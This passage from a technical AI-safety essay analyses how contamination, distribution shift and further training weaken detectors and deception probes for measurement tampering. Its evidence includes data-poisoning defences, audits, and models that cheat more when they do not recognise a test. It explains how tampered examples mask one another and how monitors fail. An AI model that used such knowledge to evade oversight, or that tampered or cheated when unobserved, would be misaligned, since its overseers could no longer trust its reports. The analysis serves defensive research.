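| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Training on the filtered labels worked almost as well as training on correct labels, even when the unfiltered labels were nearly useless. About 98% of the answers the filter kept on these exam questions were right, but only 69% were right on one set of hard mathematics problems. The filter also worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Developers cannot apply it directly to human labels, because it requires access to the labeller's activations. A person completely fooled by a replica might also show no sign of doubt for any filter to detect.

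### How tampered examples hide each other

Contamination can also harm detectors that use no labels beyond the assumption that every trusted example is normal. For example, if a detector fits a Gaussian to activations from trusted examples, a few tampered examples can distort the Gaussian it uses to define what is normal.

Suppose clean examples have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction in the activations, and tampered examples centre on a point *a* standard deviations away. If a share *c* of the trusted set is tampered, the fitted average moves to *ca*, and the fitted variance along that direction rises from 1 to 1 + *c*(1 − *c*)*a*². The centre of the tampered group now appears at a distance of

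D = (1 − *c*)*a* / √(1 + *c*(1 − *c*)*a*²)

The table uses *a* = 10. Its last column gives an approximate AUROC for a detector that combines 100 independent features, only one of which responds to the tampering.

| Contamination | Fitted average | Fitted standard deviation | Distance of tampered cases | Greatest possible distance | AUROC with 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | No limit | Above 0.999 |
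| 1% | 0.1 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.40 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.16 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.66 |

At 10% contamination, a detector with a threshold of 3 would miss most of this tampering. More extreme tampering would not stand out much better, because D cannot exceed √((1 − *c*)/*c*), however large *a* becomes. With a single feature, the tampered cases would still rank above nearly all the clean ones, so a lower threshold would catch them. With 100 features, ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the reduced signal, and the tampered cases no longer reliably rank above the clean ones.

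Statisticians call this masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) illustrates it with measurements of wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances show three mild outliers. A robust estimate fits the Gaussian to the most tightly clustered part of the data, and distances from that estimate clearly show eight. The robust estimate would also help with a contaminated trusted set, as long as the tampered cases are a small minority. However, it gives no weight to rare honest cases far from the rest, so the detector may flag more of those.

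Masking mainly hides tampering that resembles the contamination. Tampering 10 standard deviations away in another direction would still appear about 10 away. *IMPACT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in time-series detectors, which tended to miss anomalies that looked like the contaminating ones after contamination of 2% to 10%. *IMPACT* proposes using influence estimates, much as Christiano and colleagues suggested, to find the contaminating examples and relabel them as anomalies. On some datasets, the method's performance improved as contamination rose, because the relabelled examples gave it anomalies to learn from.

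Some methods are much less sensitive. Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, and it can tolerate fakes in the trusted set provided they are rarer there. Let π again be the share of fakes among untrusted positives, *c* their share among trusted positives, and *r* = *F*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) the ratio that an ideal detector would use. If the real positives have the same distribution in both sets, and so do the fakes, the probe's ideal score becomes

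*U*(*x*)/*T*(*x*) = [(1 − π) + π*r*] / [(1 − *c*) + *c**r*]

This score rises with *r* whenever *c* is below π, so with unlimited data the ranking stays perfect, but the signal gets weaker. With π at 20% and *c* at 5%, even the most obvious fake scores no more than 4, while without contamination the score has no upper limit. If *c* equals π, every example gets the same score, and if *c* is larger, the ranking reverses. This could happen for one kind of tampering even if fakes in general are rarer in the trusted set, because review removes clumsy fakes and leaves convincing ones.

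### Tolerating a small share of bad reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection could allow for contamination explicitly. In ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano considers a model with several separate reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, where reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the trusted cases. Developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones together account for less than some small share ε. Any set of reasons *S* could then be the complete set of good ones if

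Σ *p*ₖ ≥ 1 − ε, summing over the reasons in *S*

A new case passes only if every such set explains it. The rule therefore flags a case that depends on a single reason if that reason's share is at most ε, because the remaining reasons then qualify without it.

Suppose the model has four reasons to predict that the camera will show the diamond in place. In 60% of the trusted cases, nobody tries to steal the diamond, and in 30%, the lock stops a thief. In 8%, a robber has rigged the camera without the reviewers noticing, and in 2%, the AI uses an unusual defence to stop a thief.

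| Chosen ε | Reasons that a qualifying set can omit | Rigged camera (8%) | Unusual defence (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | Passes | Passes |
| 0.05 | The unusual defence | Passes | Flagged |
| 0.10 | The rigged camera, the unusual defence, or both | Flagged | Flagged |

With ε at 0.05, the rule gets both cases wrong. It accepts the camera tampering because tampering is more common than the developers assumed, and it rejects a good defence because defences of that kind are rare. No value of ε gets both right, because the rule depends on frequency and the tampering is more common than the defence.

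Christiano says to choose an ε larger than the true share of bad reasons. This protects against tampering but causes false alarms. In his extreme example, the diamond stays visible for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion. The rule would then flag every normal case, because a set of reasons can omit the one behind that case and still qualify. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. Developers could make ε smaller by preparing the trusted set more carefully, or have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur in roughly their usual proportions.

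Nobody can apply the rule to a real model yet, because it requires a way to separate the reasons and measure their shares. According to ARC's 2026 account, nobody has turned the broader approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Even with a way to separate and measure the reasons, developers would have to estimate how much of their trusted set is contaminated before they could choose ε.

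### Evidence from poisoned training data

Computer security researchers have tested the effects of contamination directly in work on data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data, often to plant a backdoor. Many defences against poisoning start from a small set of clean examples. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added some poisoned or mislabelled examples to the clean set for five such defences.

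| Defence | Size of "clean" set | Bad examples in it | What the score measures | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | 1 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | Success of the attack | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC for detecting backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 | Success of the attack | 18.8% | 62.7% |
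| MW-Net | 100 | 20 | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than random selection, which would catch half. In the table, only I-BAU deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% contamination, and two other defences do so at exactly 1%, although Zeng and colleagues write that the defences do so below 1%. MW-Net lost less than ten percentage points when a fifth of its clean set was wrong. This contrast may reflect the difference between random and systematic errors, since MW-Net defends against randomly flipped labels and the others against backdoors, but the defences also work in different ways.

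Human inspection did not reliably remove poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 small images, a tenth of them poisoned. The experts missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and about 11% when the attacker had changed both labels and images. When the attacker had changed only the images, they missed more than 86%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, inspection would reduce contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both labels and images, but only to about 9.5% for attacks that change only the images. Even 1.3% is above the 0.8% contamination that defeated I-BAU.

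Zeng and colleagues propose a remedy, META-SIFT, that looks for a clean subset automatically. It relies on the idea that a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. The algorithm searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. To make the search manageable, a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one part or the other. The algorithm repeats this several times, scores randomly altered copies of each image, averages the weights, and keeps the highest-scoring examples from each class.

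META-SIFT selected 1,000 images from a standard set of 50,000 without including any poisoned ones, for all twelve attacks tested. In one test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poisoned images using META-SIFT's selection, 89.3% using a set known to be clean, and 44.9% using a random selection. Larger selections were less reliable. On a set of 39,209 traffic-sign images, META-SIFT could pick about 4,000 clean ones when the attacker had changed labels, but precision began to fall after about 2,000 when the attacker had changed only the images.

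META-SIFT probably would not work for measurement tampering. In a fake positive that fooled the reviewers, the measurements look good and the label is "safe". A model trained on clean episodes may have learned to predict the label from how the measurements look, in which case it also predicts "safe" and the bad example has a low loss. META-SIFT would single out this example only if training on clean episodes had already produced a model that predicts whether the outcome was actually safe. Selecting the examples that fit best may also narrow the trusted set's coverage, since unusual but clean episodes fit poorly too.

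More recent automatic cleaning gives partial protection. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) contaminated clean reference sets with up to 20% anomalies, then used a cleaning step to give each example a trust weight. Normal examples received average weights between 1.12 and 1.20, and the added anomalies between 0.62 and 0.79. The cleaning step's ranking of suspicious examples had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79. This weighting reduces the influence of contamination, but it would not give a frequency detector the perfectly clean set it needs.

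### What an audit can prove

A developer who cannot check every trusted example can check a random sample. If *n* checks find no tampering, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the trusted examples have been tampered with, provided the auditor always notices tampering. With 300 checks, that limit is about 1%.

Auditors do not always notice tampering. If they recognise only a share *s* of tampered cases, they find tampering at *s* times its true rate, so the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 3/(*sn*). The miss rates of 8% and 86% in the table come from Zeng and colleagues' inspectors.

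| Tampered cases the auditor misses | Bound after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 300 |
| 8% | 1.1% | 325 |
| Half | 2.0% | 600 |
| 86% | 7.1% | 2,140 |
| All | No bound | No number is enough |

If an auditor misses half of all tampering, 300 clean checks do not rule out the levels of contamination that crippled three of the five defences in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Even a perfect auditor would need about three billion clean checks to confirm an error rate no higher than one in a billion. A developer aiming for that rate would therefore have to base the case for it on how people produced the examples.

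Developers can estimate *s* by secretly adding tampered episodes to the audit and counting how many the auditor catches. An auditor who finds 45 out of 50 has a miss rate of roughly 10% for tampering of that kind. But the people who plant these episodes can only use tricks they know. If the AI has found a trick that no person would recognise, the auditor's miss rate for it may be 100%, and the trusted set could contain any number of such episodes even if the audit finds no tampering.

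## What happens when deployment moves away from the trusted set?

An audit checks a trusted set as it was when people collected it. After that, users bring the system new kinds of work, and the developer usually keeps training it. A set that was large, varied and perfectly clean at the start can still be a poor guide a few months later.

### Three kinds of change

If developers fit a tampering detector for the SmartVault in its first month, any of the changes in the table could later make the detector less reliable.

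| What changes | Example | What goes out of date | Methods most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks | The owner starts storing paintings as well as the diamond | The range of situations in the set | All of them, especially detectors that flag whatever is unfamiliar |
| The AI's behaviour | Further training with rewards leads the AI to plans it never tried before | The range of plans, and the share that involve tampering | Evidence and dirtiness probes, which learned from the old mix of episodes |
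| The model's internal representations | The developer fine-tunes the model whose activations the detector reads | The link between activations and what they stand for | Probes, Gaussian detectors and anything else that reads activations |

The correct answer to an arithmetic question stays the same when the developer retrains the model, so the developer can run the old labeled questions through the new model and record fresh activations. A reference set for mechanistic anomaly detection is harder to reuse, because people vouched for how the old model reached its predictions. The new model might also predict that the diamond is safe, but reach that prediction for a different reason, and someone would have to vouch for that reason too.

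A developer could avoid changes in representation by keeping a frozen copy of the old model and fitting the detector to the copy. But the copy would have to judge plans from an AI that has kept learning. If the newer AI relies on a trick that the copy doesn't understand, the copy has no latent knowledge of it for the detector to elicit.

### New tasks

Changing only the style of a text can break a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. After training on varied styles, the probes averaged AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had never seen. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the failure, not the design of the probes.

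This repair takes little work because rewriting a text in another style doesn't change its label, but a new task requires new labels. Kumar also found that probes failed to transfer between domains, and the results for the repaired probes cover only new styles.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) measures how much a probe's performance can drop when the task changes. Probes trained on one source of deception data scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on data from the tests themselves scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained most of the information a detector needed, but the original probes had learned directions that did not transfer to the tests.

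One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends this after finding that the system prompt used in training explained about 71% of the variation in probe performance, on both a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Different prompts worked best for different kinds of deception. But a developer can't choose the right probe without knowing which kind to expect, which is hardest when the task is new.

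### New behaviour

Further optimization can make a detector less useful even if it ranks cases as well as before. Suppose the detector catches 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes. If 1% of all episodes involve tampering, about 0.1% of the episodes it accepts are tampered. If the AI later tampers in 10% of episodes, that share rises to about 1.2%, even though the AUROC stays the same.

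The ranking may get worse too. The evidence probe was trained on cases with contradictory measurements, and that training may be of little use if the AI now tampers in other ways. Dirtiness probing is affected as much by changes in honest behaviour as by changes in tampering. As the AI finds new ways to succeed, real positives become less like the trusted ones, so the probe gives higher dirtiness scores to episodes where nothing is wrong.

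The 2023 tampering benchmark used fixed datasets and no optimization against the detectors, so it did not test any of this. Roger and colleagues also drew the untrusted examples for fitting and scoring from the same generators. A deployed detector would have that advantage only if the developer kept collecting new episodes as the AI changed.

### Do probes survive further training?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a distilled reasoning model, made by fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was the original developer's chat version. The table gives AUROCs on kinds of prompt that were absent from the probes' training data.

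| Base model | Base | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, refitted | Chat, old probe | Chat, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes lost at most 0.011 and sometimes gained. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

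The activations had still moved a good deal. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors. A probe's score does not change when activations move at right angles to its weights. In a simple model with two round clouds of points, a probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the clouds when the direction turns by an angle θ. For 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models did better than this, keeping between 88% and 98% of the separation. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a developer would have to test the probe directly.

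Reinforcement learning may be a harder case. Tsatsos could not test it because the available models trained only in that way had barely changed from their base models. Jayabahu cites a much worse result from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained four models by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The probes' mean AUROC outside their own domain fell to 0.376, even though nothing in the training targeted them.

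The standard deviation was 0.261. If this is the spread across the four models, the standard error is about 0.13, and the mean is within one standard error of guessing. In that case, the result is better evidence that the probes had become unreliable than that they had reversed. Matching labels can also push a score below 0.5, but Jayabahu did not test whether they explain this failure.

The two results are compatible. Taufeeque and colleagues' figure reflects both further training and a change of domain, and a probe for harmful requests may not face the same problems as one for deception. What the model learns may also matter more than how long it trains. In three of Jayabahu's reinforcement learning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer probe collapsed only as the model began lying on nearly every rival trial, while middle layers still held the true answer.

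A probe can also fail when the model's weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines prompt adaptation, which trains the prompt instead of the model. A probe fitted under the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with that prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 with the adapted ones. Padding the original prompt to the same length caused a similar decline, so a drop in a probe's score doesn't show that the model has started to work differently.

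### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee, such as a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a developer holds back 999 clean examples from fitting and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of their scores. If a new clean case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th in the combined set. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

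This is true of any detector, even one that assigns scores at random, which would also catch only 1% of tampering. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of 999 examples. For 95% of these sets, the true rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The argument breaks down once new cases stop resembling the trusted ones. Suppose 20% of deployed cases are of a new kind, and 30% of those exceed the threshold although nothing is wrong with them. The alarm rate is then

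0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

Nearly nine in ten of these alarms come from the new kind of case. If the developer knew only that 20% of cases were new, the alarm rate could be from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how the detector scored them.

A rise from 1% to 6.8% is easy to notice, because in 1,000 cases the developer would expect about 10 alarms and get about 68. The developer couldn't tell from the count alone whether new work or more tampering caused the rise. A change that lowers the scores of bad cases is more dangerous, because it produces no extra alarms. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original test set, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one.

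A probe can also need a new threshold even when it still ranks examples well. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded alarming but were harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts, even though their AUROCs had hardly changed. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore reset its threshold, which requires clean examples that resemble the new cases.

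### Models that can recognise a test

Trusted examples may also differ from real use because the model can detect that they are tests. Christiano and colleagues raised an early version of this concern in 2021, writing that a powerful enough model can probably detect whether an input could plausibly appear in its training set. If the model answers honestly only because that achieves a low loss, its answers may change badly on inputs that could never have appeared there, such as questions whose answers nobody can check.

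Researchers now measure a related ability called evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to recognise that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports results for 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes on the models' activations could separate tests from deployment, and the signal grew steadily with model size.

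Recent commercial models also show signs of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural audits, the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema points out that the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

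One small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did measure an effect on behaviour. It placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

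If the pattern holds more widely, a developer who collected 1,000 episodes from obvious tests would find about 70 with cheating and remove them to get a clean trusted set. But the same model would cheat in about 340 of 1,000 episodes that it did not recognise as tests. The labels would all be correct, but the set would represent the model's behaviour only when it detects a test.

Detectors might pick up whether the model represents an episode as a test or as real, instead of whether tampering occurred. A dirtiness probe could use this difference to separate trusted from untrusted episodes, but the difference would not help it rank deployed episodes if the model represents nearly all of them as real. A Gaussian detector might flag most deployed episodes because they differ from the trusted set in this way. Developers could take trusted episodes from real use and verify the outcomes afterwards,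 but this is slow and works only for outcomes that people can eventually check.

### Refitting and refreshing

If only the model's representations have changed, the developer can refit the detector on the old examples. This requires running the new model once over a few hundred or a few thousand texts, but it doesn't require new labels. In Tsatsos's experiments, refitting raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033 compared with reusing the old probe.

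Each refit can also change which rule the probe learns. A frozen probe and a refitted one can agree on every trusted example and still rank other examples in opposite orders. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both.

New tasks and new behaviour need new examples. The untrusted half of a tampering dataset is easy to refresh because the measurements are available for every episode, but people must vouch for each new case added to the trusted half. *Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that the number of examples can matter. In its tests of sabotage probes on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, more training examples improved every probe, while spreading a fixed number of examples over more families of scenario helped little. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for probes of correct and incorrect answers, so a developer can't assume that either result applies to a new task.

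The main weakness of refreshing the trusted set is that people can vouch only for cases they understand, and further reinforcement learning may leave fewer of those. The refreshed set would then include the simpler part of the model's new work but still omit the plans that most need checking.

### Abstaining and asking people

A detector can instead decline to judge unfamiliar cases. In the earlier example, abstaining on every new kind of case would restore the 1% false-alarm rate for the rest, but would leave a fifth of the system's work unjudged. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise new cases. If the test for novelty missed a tenth of them, and 30% of those missed cases still exceeded the threshold, the false-alarm rate among the cases judged would be about 1.7%.

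Abstaining also means rejecting unfamiliar successes, which Roger and colleagues want a tampering detector to accept. If the developer discards unfamiliar episodes during training, the AI gets no reward for good new solutions.

The developer could send flagged cases to human reviewers, but reviewing them takes time. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a day, ten of them involve tampering, and the detector flags all ten. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers look at about 110 cases and find tampering in one of every 11. At 6.8%, they look at about 690 and find it in one of every 69. If each review takes ten minutes, the daily work rises from about 18 hours to 115.

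Extra reviewers don't help with cases that people cannot judge. A reviewer may clear a flagged episode because the tampering is convincing. If the developer then updates the trusted set with cleared episodes, the set will include a tampered one.
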